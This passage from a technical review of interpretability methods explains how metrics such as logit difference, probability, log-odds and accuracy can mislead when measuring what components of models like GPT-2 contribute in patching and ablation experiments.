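The mean and standard deviation are computed over the vector's entries, and the weights and bias are constants learned in training. A component that increases the standard deviation makes the normalization step divide by a larger number. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 without the component and 12 with it, and the vector it adds doesn't otherwise affect the logits. Every logit difference then shrinks to 10/12 of its size, except for the part due to the learned bias, which is added after the division. Llama models use a variant without the bias, so the whole difference shrinks.

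Stolfo and colleagues showed in 2024 that some neurons, called entropy neurons, work largely in this way. They change the output's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, but have little effect on the ranking of the tokens. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

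To test the mechanism, the researchers set each neuron's activation to its average, first letting the standard deviation change and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made the effect on the model's loss much smaller for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

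One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when the text repeats an earlier passage, where the model would otherwise be very confident. Keeping the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

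Such a neuron has almost no effect in direct logit attribution, which holds the standard deviation fixed, but in an ablation it can look like a component that suppresses the correct answer. The next table compares the ablation of two invented neurons, one that only shrinks the logits and one that always lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.4.

| Logit difference | Before ablation | Without the shrinking neuron (× 1.2) | Without the suppressing neuron (+ 0.4) |
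|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, model right | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Prompt 2, model right | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Prompt 3, model wrong | −2 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Mean | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Splitting the results by correct answer doesn't distinguish a change of scale from a task-dependent contribution. If the model is usually right, a larger scale and a task-dependent contribution would both raise the mean logit difference, whether A or B is correct. Plotting the change on each prompt against the original logit difference is more informative. A change of scale gives a straight line through the origin and leaves restricted accuracy unchanged. If the scale is larger, the difference becomes more negative where the model was wrong. The analyst can also repeat the ablation with the standard deviation fixed at its original value, which removes the part of the effect that was due to scale.

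A change of scale can look like recovery in a patching experiment. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3, the clean run has +3, and a patch multiplies every logit difference by f, the recovery is (1 − f)/2. Shrinking the logits by 20% therefore counts as 10% recovery. As f approaches zero, recovery approaches 50%, as in the damage example.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provided further evidence in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant scaling. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons' effect, so replacing the standard deviation may not account for the whole change,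 but the result fits the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed.

The same study also measured the error in direct logit attribution that comes from ignoring changes of scale. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution differed from the measured direct effect on the correct token's logit by 49% of the average effect. The error was zero when the scaling was constant. The error could be smaller for logit differences, because a change of scale moves a single logit in proportion to its value but moves a logit difference only in proportion to the gap between the two logits.

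These papers use "direct effect" in two ways. Stolfo and colleagues measure it with the standard deviation held fixed, while Baroni and colleagues let the standard deviation change. Poonia and Jain swap a component's output just before the final normalisation, so their direct effects presumably include changes of scale too.

Later work suggests that entropy neurons do more than change the scale. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements to continue, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages. Of the answers from Phi-1.5 that had originally matched neither the truth nor the prompt, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. The highest rate for entropy neurons was 6.2%, in Llama 3 8B.

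Changing only the scale would not alter which token ranks first, except through the learned bias, which Llama 3 lacks. Part of the explanation may be that Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons differently, without requiring large output weights. The effect is also small. When Phi-1.5 had answered from memory, 99.5% of its answers stayed the same. Even so, calling a component an entropy neuron is not enough reason to dismiss its effect on the logit difference, and the ablation with a fixed standard deviation is still worth running.

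Scale also matters when comparing two models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. But neurons with similar weights can still differ in how active they are. A larger logit difference in the post-trained model may therefore reflect a change of scale rather than a better ability to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

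## When probability understates a contribution, and when it exaggerates one

How far a component moves the probability of the correct answer depends largely on where that probability starts. If only the correct answer's logit changes, a small change d moves the probability by about

P(r) × (1 − P(r)) × d

The product P(r) × (1 − P(r)) peaks at 0.25 when P(r) is one half and shrinks towards zero as P(r) approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to the correct answer's logit from three invented starting points. In the last two rows, all the probability is split between two candidates.

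| Starting point | P(correct) before | P(correct) after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.006 |
| Logit difference of 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| Logit difference of 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9997 | +0.002 |

The same contribution looks about 60 times larger in the middle than near zero, and about 180 times larger than near one.

The probabilities below 0.1 that Shi found for "Acceptable" are not all so low that a change in the logit would barely move them. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.01 only to 0.07, but it raises 0.1 to 0.45.

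Probability also understates a change of preference when other tokens have most of the probability. Suppose two candidates together have 2% of the probability, and a component raises the correct one's logit by 1 and lowers the wrong one's by 1, changing the logit difference from −1 to +1. P(correct) rises from 0.005 to 0.015. If the two candidates had all the probability, the same component would raise P(correct) from 0.27 to 0.73.

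### The negative heads that probability missed

Two of the heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the correct name's logit. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda checked whether activation patching would find them. They corrupted 500 prompts by swapping the repeated name, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both heads when they used logit difference or KL divergence, but missed 11.10 when they used probability.

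In the corrupted runs, the original correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the threshold for a negative head at −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it missed the threshold even though patching it removed nearly three quarters of the name's remaining probability. To reach the threshold, a head had to remove about 90% of that probability, as head 10.7 must have done.

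Patching heads that help could change the name's probability far more. That probability was 0.48 on clean prompts, so a patch could raise it by about 0.45 before reaching the clean level. Large positive effects also increase the standard deviation, which moves the threshold for negative heads closer to the lowest value a patch can produce.

Zhang and Nanda then used a stronger corruption that replaces all three names with unrelated ones, so "John and Mary ... John" becomes "Alice and Bob ... Carol". This lowered the original name's probability to 0.0005. They missed both negative heads when they measured probability, but still found them using logit difference.

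A third version changed only the first mention of each name, by substituting random names or adding noise. It mainly picked out the heads that write names to the output. These are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which raise the correct name, and the two negative heads.

| Corruption | Metric | Positive heads found | Negative heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
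| Random names | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| Random names | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

With random names, probability also missed two of the three heads that help. The correct name no longer appears in the prompt, so its probability presumably starts near zero, and one head alone may not raise it much. The failure of KL divergence is harder to explain, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the correct name's probability, and that logarithm has no lower bound.

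Raising the baseline probability can help reveal negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name instead of swapping it, the correct name kept a probability of 0.13, and they detected both negative heads using probability as the metric. But head 0.10, which earlier work had found to help with the task, also got a negative score, which is another sign that the noise disrupted the model. A safer way to raise the baseline is to patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. The correct name then starts at 0.48, so its probability can rise or fall. Zhang and Nanda did not test this direction.

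### Equal contributions that look unequal

Probability can exaggerate a contribution too. In the earlier four-shift example, a common shift of 2 raised P(correct) from 0.245 to 0.576 without changing the model's preference between the candidates. Probability can also make a component that does favour the correct answer look much more important than others that contribute just as much.

In this invented example, the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and a logit difference of −6. Four layers each add 3 to its logit, and no other logit changes.

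| Metric | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| P(correct) | 0.001 | +0.019 | +0.268 | +0.603 | +0.104 |
| Log P(correct) | −6.91 | +2.98 | +2.68 | +1.13 | +0.11 |
| Restricted probability | 0.002 | +0.045 | +0.453 | +0.453 | +0.045 |

The jump in probability at layer 3 depends partly on the first two layers, which have already raised the logit difference to a point where adding 3 changes the probability a lot. Any layer that added 3 at that point would produce the same jump, but a plot of probability makes it look as if the answer comes from layer 3 alone.

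Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference appears as a jump in probability, which levels off after layer 18. They warn that patching plots of probability are overly sharp for this reason.

Some of Zhang and Nanda's other results fit this description. They studied a four-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function by naming its next argument. At the last position, they detected four heads with logit difference but only two with probability. Earlier work had identified those two, heads 3.0 and 3.6, as the ones that move the argument's name there. At the position of the name itself, they detected three more heads with logit difference and none with probability. The shorter list produced by probability is easier to interpret, but it may leave out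 heads whose effects were too small to lift the probability from a low baseline.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In 2022 Meng and colleagues proposed that models retrieve a fact at the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda measured how much the evidence for this depends on the metric. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

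| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token looks much more important than the middle tokens when measured by probability. With logit difference, their totals are closer, and under noise the middle tokens have the larger total. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency when they restored different numbers of layers and when they tested the larger model GPT-J.

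The metrics give different ratios, but these don't show which metric is right, since nobody knows the true ratio. The curve of the softmax could produce such a gap by itself. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.001, and restoring the last subject token adds 6 to its logit while restoring the middle tokens adds 3, the gains in probability are 0.287 and 0.019, a ratio of about 15 compared with 2 for the logits.

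But the two positions might also have different effects. Restoring a middle token might mainly weaken the wrong city, which would raise the logit difference and barely affect P(correct). Restoring the last subject token might promote cities in general, which would raise P(correct) and leave the logit difference unchanged. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by reporting the change in each city's log probability.

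### Dividing by a small number

A ratio of probabilities can exaggerate even more than a difference. In their 2023 work on arithmetic, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan averaged two relative changes, the rise in the correct answer's probability and the fall in the wrong answer's:

½ × [ (patched P(r) − corrupted P(r)) / corrupted P(r) + (corrupted P(w) − patched P(w)) / patched P(w) ]

Zhang and Nanda applied this metric to GPT-J and found an extremely pronounced peak when they corrupted the prompts by changing the numbers. The first term usually dominated because the corrupted run gave the correct answer a tiny probability, and dividing by that probability magnified the differences between layers.

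The first term equals e^x − 1, where x is the change in log P(r). If one layer raises log P(r) by 2 and another raises it by 4, the term is 6.4 for the first layer and 53.6 for the second. The metric therefore has no floor problem, but it greatly exaggerates the gap between the layer with the strongest effect and the others.

The denominator of normalised recovery can also become small. *Beyond Patching* reports scores above 1.5 and below −0.5 for the greater-than task in Pythia-160M, although the scale is meant to run from 0 to 1. The paper attributes these scores to a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and randomly ordered heads gave equally unstable scores. Using logit difference does not prevent this problem if the two runs are too close together. Datta and colleagues used only pairs of prompts on which the clean logit difference was positive and exceeded the corrupted one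 by more than 0.5. This avoids tiny denominators, but like any filter it can unbalance the data.

### When probability is the right measure

If the model samples from its full distribution, P(correct) is the chance that it writes the correct token next. This chance can be modest even when the logit difference is large. On the clean factual prompts, GPT-2 XL had an average logit difference of 6.85, which means odds of about 940 to 1 for the right answer over the chosen wrong one, but its average probability for the right answer was only 49%. A component that suppressed the other tokens could nearly double that probability without changing the logit difference.

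The competitors can be plausible answers that the analyst left off the list. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* relabelled multiple-choice options with letters such as Q, Z, R and X. In Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the internal states sometimes favoured the usual labels A to D at first and switched to the letters in the prompt only in a late layer. This switch would be visible in P(Q) but not in the logit difference between Q and Z. The researchers also plotted the highest score of any other token at each layer, which shows the layer at which an answer overtakes the rest of the vocabulary.

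The case for probability is stronger when a task has many correct answers. For the greater-than task, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* takes the total probability of the years after the starting year and subtracts that of all other two-digit years, giving a score from −1 to 1. Every valid year counts in proportion to its probability, and the score avoids the problem that summed logits have when the two sets differ in size. For subject-verb agreement, *Beyond Patching* likewise sums probabilities over about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs. It treats logit difference as only an approximation for such tasks. In the greater-than task, for example, logit difference compares the year just after the starting year with "01", ignoring all other valid years.

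However, the gap doesn't prove that a model compares years. The starting years in the dataset ran from 02 to 98, so a model that always answered "99" would have a perfect gap of 1 for all of them, and even varying the starting year would not reveal this fixed preference. The original study therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the starting year minus that of the year just before it. For the model that always answers "99", this is zero unless the starting year is 98.

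GPT-2 small had a gap of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. To test their circuit, the researchers ran the rest of the model on prompts with the starting year 01. The gap fell to 72.7%, but the sharpness rose to 8%. Judged by the gap alone, the circuit looks like a slightly weaker copy of the full model, but its boundary between valid and invalid years was sharper.

The gap also can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by only 18.3 percentage points from 81.7%. Ablating a component that hinders the model therefore can't raise the average gap much, while ablating one that helps can lower it much more.

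*Beyond Patching* also recommends the probability gap for single-token answers when nearby tokens absorb a disproportionate share of the probability, or when prompts differ greatly in total probability mass. It describes the gap as more directly comparable across such prompts than logit difference. This depends on what the analyst wants to compare. With two candidates,

gap = answer mass × tanh(logit difference / 2)

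Suppose the logit difference between two candidate answers is 2 on each of two prompts. The gap between their probabilities is 0.69 on a prompt where their combined probability is 0.9, and 0.08 where it is 0.1. The logit difference is the same because the model's preference between the candidates is the same. The probability gap is the better measure if the analyst also wants to know how likely the model is to name either candidate.

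Datta and colleagues use logit difference for patching and keep the probability gap for the final output, where its scale is easier to interpret. With the other logits fixed, the gap's response to the correct token's logit shrinks towards zero as that token's probability does. Datta and colleagues give the opposite as one reason for their choice, saying that the gap is disproportionately sensitive to small logit changes once the model has suppressed the correct token. The gap's low sensitivity still supports using logit difference for patching, since a metric that barely moves is a poor measure of recovery.

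### Log probability and restricted probability as remedies

Log probability largely removes the floor. In the first table, the rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.007 is 1.99 in log probability, almost the full 2 that the component added. Head 11.10 lowers the probability of the correct name from about 0.03 to 0.008, which is a change of −1.3 in log probability, as large as a rise from 0.03 to 0.11.

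Log probability still has a ceiling. In the four-layer example, each layer contributes 3, but log probability rises by almost 3 at the first layer and by only 0.11 at the last. The log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), would rise by 3 at every layer, so using them removes both limits. But neither log probability nor log-odds excludes a common shift.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles this by reporting the logit difference and the log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers for each patch in Qwen3-4B. The log probabilities show which answer became more or less likely. If a patch raises both by 1.5, the logit difference stays the same, but the analyst can still see that both answers became more likely.

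Restricted probability is unaffected by an equal shift in both candidates' logits. When the two candidates held only 2% of the probability, it would have risen from 0.27 to 0.73. However, it is bounded by 0 and 1, and it can be very close to 1 while ordinary probability is near 0.5, where ordinary probability is most sensitive to a change in logits. A logit difference of 6.85, GPT-2 XL's average on the factual prompts, corresponds to a restricted probability of 0.999. Adding 2 to the correct answer's logit would raise that by less than 0.001, but it would raise an ordinary probability of 0.49 to 0.88.

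With more than two candidates, restricted probability has another advantage over a comparison with the average wrong answer, because it gives more weight to strong wrong answers than to weak ones.

The change in log P(correct) is the sum of the change in log restricted probability and the change in log answer mass, so reporting both terms keeps both kinds of information. For layer 3 in the four-layer example, 0.64 of the total change of 1.13 comes from a better choice between the candidates, and 0.49 comes from a greater chance of naming either one.

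## What accuracy and answer flips leave out

Accuracy reduces each prompt to right or wrong. A component therefore affects it only on prompts where it moves the correct answer past a rival. Call the correct answer's logit minus the strongest wrong candidate's logit the margin. Suppose that a model has these margins on ten invented prompts:

−3, −1, −0.4, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.6, 2.5, 4, 5

Seven of the ten margins are positive, so restricted accuracy is 70%. Three components each add 1 to every margin, and a fourth adds 3 to only the last two.

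| Components removed | Correct answers | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1.09 |
| One worth 1 on every prompt | 5 | 0.09 |
| Two of them | 3 | −0.91 |
| All three | 2 | −1.91 |
| Only the one worth 3 on the last two prompts | 7 | 0.49 |

Removing the three equal components loses two, two and one correct answers respectively, depending on how many margins lay between 0 and 1 when each was removed. Removing the fourth loses none, although it lowers the mean margin by 0.6. Removing a component that contributed 0.4 to the margin on the fourth prompt alone would lose one correct answer but lower the mean margin by only 0.04. The order of removal also matters, because removing the fourth component after the other three reduces the number of correct answers from two to zero.

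Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can make a substantial contributor look unimportant because it crosses no threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to cross it. In their Eiffel Tower example, the correct answer moves into second and then first place around layer 15 of GPT-2 medium, about two layers before its probability jumps. An analyst could therefore pick a different layer as decisive for the same prompt depending on whether they measured rank or probability.

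### Restricted and full-vocabulary accuracy

An answer that beats every token in the vocabulary also beats the other candidates, so full-vocabulary accuracy cannot exceed restricted accuracy. A common shift leaves restricted accuracy unchanged but can move full-vocabulary accuracy anywhere from zero up to the restricted accuracy. Suppose that on four of the seven prompts with positive margins, the logit for "the" is 1 higher than the correct answer's. Full-vocabulary accuracy is then 3 out of 10. A component that adds 2 to every candidate's logit raises it to 7 out of 10, which equals the restricted accuracy, so a larger common shift cannot raise it further.

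In the test set of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on about 99% of indirect-object prompts, but its accuracy was about 91%. On roughly 8% of the prompts, then, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one but a lower logit than some third token. A head that raises the logits of all names could correct these cases only where the third token is not a name.

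The distinction also affects how to interpret ablations of induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. Earlier studies found that removing these heads damages a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the induction heads in Llama 3 8B with their rankings of heads that write in the label directions and heads that favour the correct label. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% in the first ranking but only the top 50% in the second. Much of the damage may therefore come from the model no longer naming a valid label, a failure that restricted accuracy would not measure.

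Full-vocabulary accuracy can also miss useful information. In the trivia experiment by Guo and colleagues, the restricted probability of "True" was informative, but each Qwen3 model's most likely token was one of the prompt's own option labels on at least 463 of the 500 questions. Full-vocabulary accuracy would count those judgements as failures because neither "True" nor "False" ranked first.

### Accuracy for each correct answer

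Total accuracy can hide a fixed preference. Suppose there are twenty prompts, ten with A correct and ten with B correct, and each group has the ten margins above.

| | A correct | B correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No component | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| A always +1.1 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct answer +1.1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

The preference for A changes four answers but does not change the total number correct. This exact balance is a coincidence. With a preference of 1.5, the total would be 13. If A were correct on 80% of the prompts and each group's accuracy stayed the same, total accuracy would rise from 70% to 82%. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer shows the preference in all these cases.

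Counting the changes by direction partly solves this problem. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), which studies latent reasoning during training, reports the share of correct answers that a patch makes wrong and the share of wrong answers that it makes right. In the example, adding the preference for A makes 2 of 14 correct answers wrong and 2 of 6 wrong answers right. These rates show changes that cancel out in the total, but they don't show that every gain was on an A question and every loss on a B question. With more than two candidates, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. Neither rate includes these switches, though the paper's overall rate of changed outputs does.

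### The same patches scored two ways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) directly compares logit difference with answer flips. The researchers patched GPT-2 small between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model give the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. They measured the fractional fall in logit difference, 1 − patched / original, and the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

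Some patches replaced a whole set of activations, and others changed only one direction within it. The researchers found most of these directions by training them to alter the model's answer, but they calculated the gradient direction from the attention of the heads that copy names to the output.

| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
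| Trained direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| All of the residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A patch that removes nearly half of the logit difference flips hardly any answers, which is why the researchers prefer the logit difference. Four heads write the information about name order and three others do most of the reading, so one component will rarely change the answer on its own. If each component removed 50% of the logit difference and the effects added up, three of them would turn an average difference of 3.5 into −1.75.

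The paper states that a fall above 100% means the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. The gradient direction is a counterexample, because patching it gives a fall of 111.5% but flips fewer than half of the answers. This may be because the metric averages a ratio over prompts. For example, falls of 50%, 90% and 200% on three prompts average 113%, but only the third answer flips. If the flip rate covers the full vocabulary, a token other than the two names may also have ranked first on some prompts.

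The higher sensitivity of the logit difference is a drawback here, because it picks up a 46.7% fall in the MLP layer that the researchers consider illusory. The trained direction has one part that varies with the order of the names but can't affect the layer's output, and another that can affect the output but normally varies little. Patching uses the variation in the first part to activate the second. When the researchers removed the first part, the logit difference fell by only 13.5%.

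An analyst using the flip rate would have dismissed this direction, but only because its effect was too small to change many answers. A similar patch of 100 directions in the same layer flipped 13% of answers. The evidence against the direction comes from the extra patches. One of these, a patch of the whole layer, slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

### Requiring a minimum answer mass

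A patch that badly damages the model's output can flip an answer by accident. If the patch leaves "cat" with a probability of 0.002 and "dog" with 0.001, comparing only those two words will show a switch from "dog" to "cat", although the model would almost certainly write something else.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, guard against this with a threshold. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. A flip counted only if the two answer words together held at least 0.30 of the probability. With this threshold, random vectors of matched size produced a flip rate of only about 0.02. They may still have disrupted the model's answers, because a patch that fails the threshold scores the same as one with no effect, so the number of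 patches that fail is also worth reporting.

The threshold can't detect a fixed preference. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.85 and "cat" 0.05, and a patch always adds 5 to the logit of "cat", whatever the number is. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.89 and the answer mass rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so the flip counts.

Thavarasa and Sukumar deal with this differently, by patching in both directions. A patch that always favours "cat" would turn "dog" into "cat" but never the reverse, so its pooled flip rate could not exceed about one half. When they patched from a prompt whose number called for the other answer, the pooled rate at the selected layer was between 0.96 and 1.00 in every model and language, which a fixed preference can't explain.

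The threshold also does not show whether an effect extends beyond the words tested. The researchers trained a direction that switched "dog" and "cat" on every held-out prompt in all three models. The same direction switched at most 1.3% of answers when applied to "fox" and "owl".

A mass of 0.30 also doesn't guarantee that the model would write either word. In the forecasting experiment by Guo and colleagues, the small model SmolLM2 gave the five permitted numbers a median mass of 0.39 over 64 prompts. At least 32 prompts would have passed a threshold of 0.30, but a permitted number was the most likely token on only 18, so some other token was most likely on at least 14 of the passing prompts. A stricter threshold of 0.5 helps. It disagreed with a direct check of the most likely token on only 13 of 1,024 readings from eight models, taken with and without added words at the start of the reply.

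### Confirming a whole circuit

Accuracy is the right measure for confirming that a whole circuit reproduces a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish this from searching for components, where partial effects matter. To confirm a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it at once and check whether it still gives the model's answers, so they don't need to measure each component's contribution.

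An average logit difference isn't enough to answer that question, because gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compared each circuit's choice among the candidates with the full model's, separately for prompts that the model got right and wrong. The table gives results with mean ablation for two tasks, the indirect-object task and naming a Python function's next argument. ACDC is an automated search method that removes connections one at a time.

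| Circuit | Recovered logit difference | Same answer where the model is right | Same answer where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, found by hand | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Python arguments, found by hand | 102% | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Python arguments, ACDC with 52 connections | 99% | 74.8% | 37.2% |

On the Python task, both circuits recover almost exactly the right average but fail to reproduce about a quarter of the model's correct answers. On the indirect-object task, the circuit reproduces almost all of the model's correct answers but misses most of its errors. A single agreement rate would not show these misses, because the model was wrong on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

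Errors often have margins near zero, so small disturbances can change the answer. The researchers therefore also compared right and wrong answers with similar margins. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the difference in margins explained why a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced more correct answers than errors. The circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with matched margins, compared with 54.9% of the errors. For the hand-found indirect-object circuit, the gap remained after matching, with 94.9% of correct answers reproduced and 14.8% of errors. Something outside that circuit must contribute to the model's mistakes. However, reproducing those mistakes would not prove a mechanism, since a simple bonus for the wrong name can also flip answers.

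All of these agreement rates compare only the candidate answers. A circuit could score 100% on indirect objects while ranking "the" above both names on every prompt. Testing whether the circuit completes the sentence as the model does requires comparing their top tokens across the full vocabulary.

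## Testing whether a component computes the answer or only favours it

The quickest test of whether a component responds to the question is to change the correct answer and see whether the component's effect changes with it. A component can pass this test without computing the answer, so the next steps are to compare it with a constant bonus, relabel the answers and ablate it on other tasks. Each step takes more work than the one before, and a component that fails the first needs no further testing.

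### Swapping the correct answer

The analyst needs pairs of prompts that differ in which answer is correct and in as little else as possible. In the indirect-object task, this means changing which name appears twice. For a multiple-choice question, it means moving the correct option to another letter.

With two candidates, let dA be the component's average effect on the logit difference (correct minus wrong) where A is correct, and dB its average effect where B is correct. For an ablation, the effect is the unablated value minus the ablated one. If the component makes a task-dependent contribution t and has a fixed preference b for A, then

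dA = t + b

dB = t − b

Solving for the two unknowns gives

t = (dA + dB) / 2

b = (dA − dB) / 2

If dA is 1.5 and dB is 0.3, the component has a task-dependent contribution of 0.9 and a fixed preference of 0.6 for A. An analyst who used only prompts where A is correct would have credited it with 1.5. The formula also works on unbalanced data because it weights both groups of prompts equally.

The intervention must change the component's constant output, as zero ablation does. With mean ablation over the task's own prompts, b would be near zero whatever the component does.

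The formula also describes only averages. A component that adds 2 to A's logit when A is correct, and otherwise does nothing, has a dA of 2 and a dB of 0, so t and b are both 1, even though it never favours A on a prompt where B is correct. Only the individual logits show that the component detects just one of the two answers.

With four answers, starting from those logits is easier. The next table shows how much a hypothetical component adds to each letter's logit, averaged over prompts with the same correct letter.

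| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B correct | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C correct | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| D correct | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average of all 16 cells, 1.3, is the common shift. Subtracting it from the bottom row gives the fixed preferences, +0.9 for A and −0.3 for each of the others. The task-dependent contribution is the average of the four diagonal cells, where the letter is correct, minus the average of the other twelve. The correct letter gains 2.2 on average and a wrong letter 1.0, so the component adds 1.2 to the logit difference because of the question.

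Individual cells in the table can be more informative than these summaries. A component that adds 1.2 to D when D is correct, and does nothing else, has a task-dependent contribution of only 0.3 and a preference of 0.225 for D, but the table would show one large cell and fifteen zeros. Several of Chinchilla's MLP layers came close to this pattern, helping strongly with only one or two letters.

The prompts in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* suit such a table because each question appears in four versions, with the correct option in a different position each time. A model that always gives the same letter therefore scores exactly 25%. Olmo and Llama treated the four letters much alike, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A fairly strongly at layer 20, perhaps because the token is so common in text. From layer 22 onwards, it treated the letters similarly. On prompts where A was correct, layer 20 would have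 looked like an early stage of finding the answer.

A head that follows a cue correlated with the answer also passes this test. Suppose the correct option is the longest on 70% of questions, and a head always adds 2 to the logit of the longest option's letter. When the analyst moves the correct option to another letter, its length moves with it. The correct letter gains 1.4 on average and each wrong letter gains 0.2, which gives a task-dependent contribution of 1.2 and no fixed preference. To detect this, the analyst needs questions on which the longest option is wrong. On those questions, the head lowers the logit difference (by 0.67 if the metric subtracts the average logit of the wrong letters).

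### Comparing with a constant bonus

The analyst can imitate a fixed preference by adding a constant to one answer's output logit, then check how much of the observed effect this reproduces.

In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) used this baseline to study learned prefixes, which are short sequences of trained vectors placed before a prompt. The prompts contained syllogisms, and the model had to judge either whether the argument was valid or whether its statements could all be true together. Chen trained prefixes to change the answer from "valid" to "invalid", or from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". No added premise could justify either change, so every successful prefix caused an error.

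Chen measured two rates on questions that the model had answered correctly without a prefix. The flip rate is the share of targeted answers that changed as intended. The damage rate is the share of the other questions, where the intended answer was already right, that the model then got wrong. In Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, the learned prefixes had high flip rates and a damage rate of at most 1.8%. A plain score bonus for the intended answer did almost as well, so these rates alone don't show that the prefixes precisely edit the model's logic.

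| | "Unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable" | "Valid" to "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| Bonus of 2 | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Bonus of 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned prefixes | 75.8% to 90.3% | 72.0% to 89.6% |

The ranges for the learned prefixes cover three test conditions, including new wordings and rephrased prompts. The bonus caused no damage at any size because raising the intended answer's score cannot hurt on questions where that answer is right. A low damage rate was therefore not evidence of precision. The test set contained only six targeted logical forms for each direction, so the percentages are rough, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

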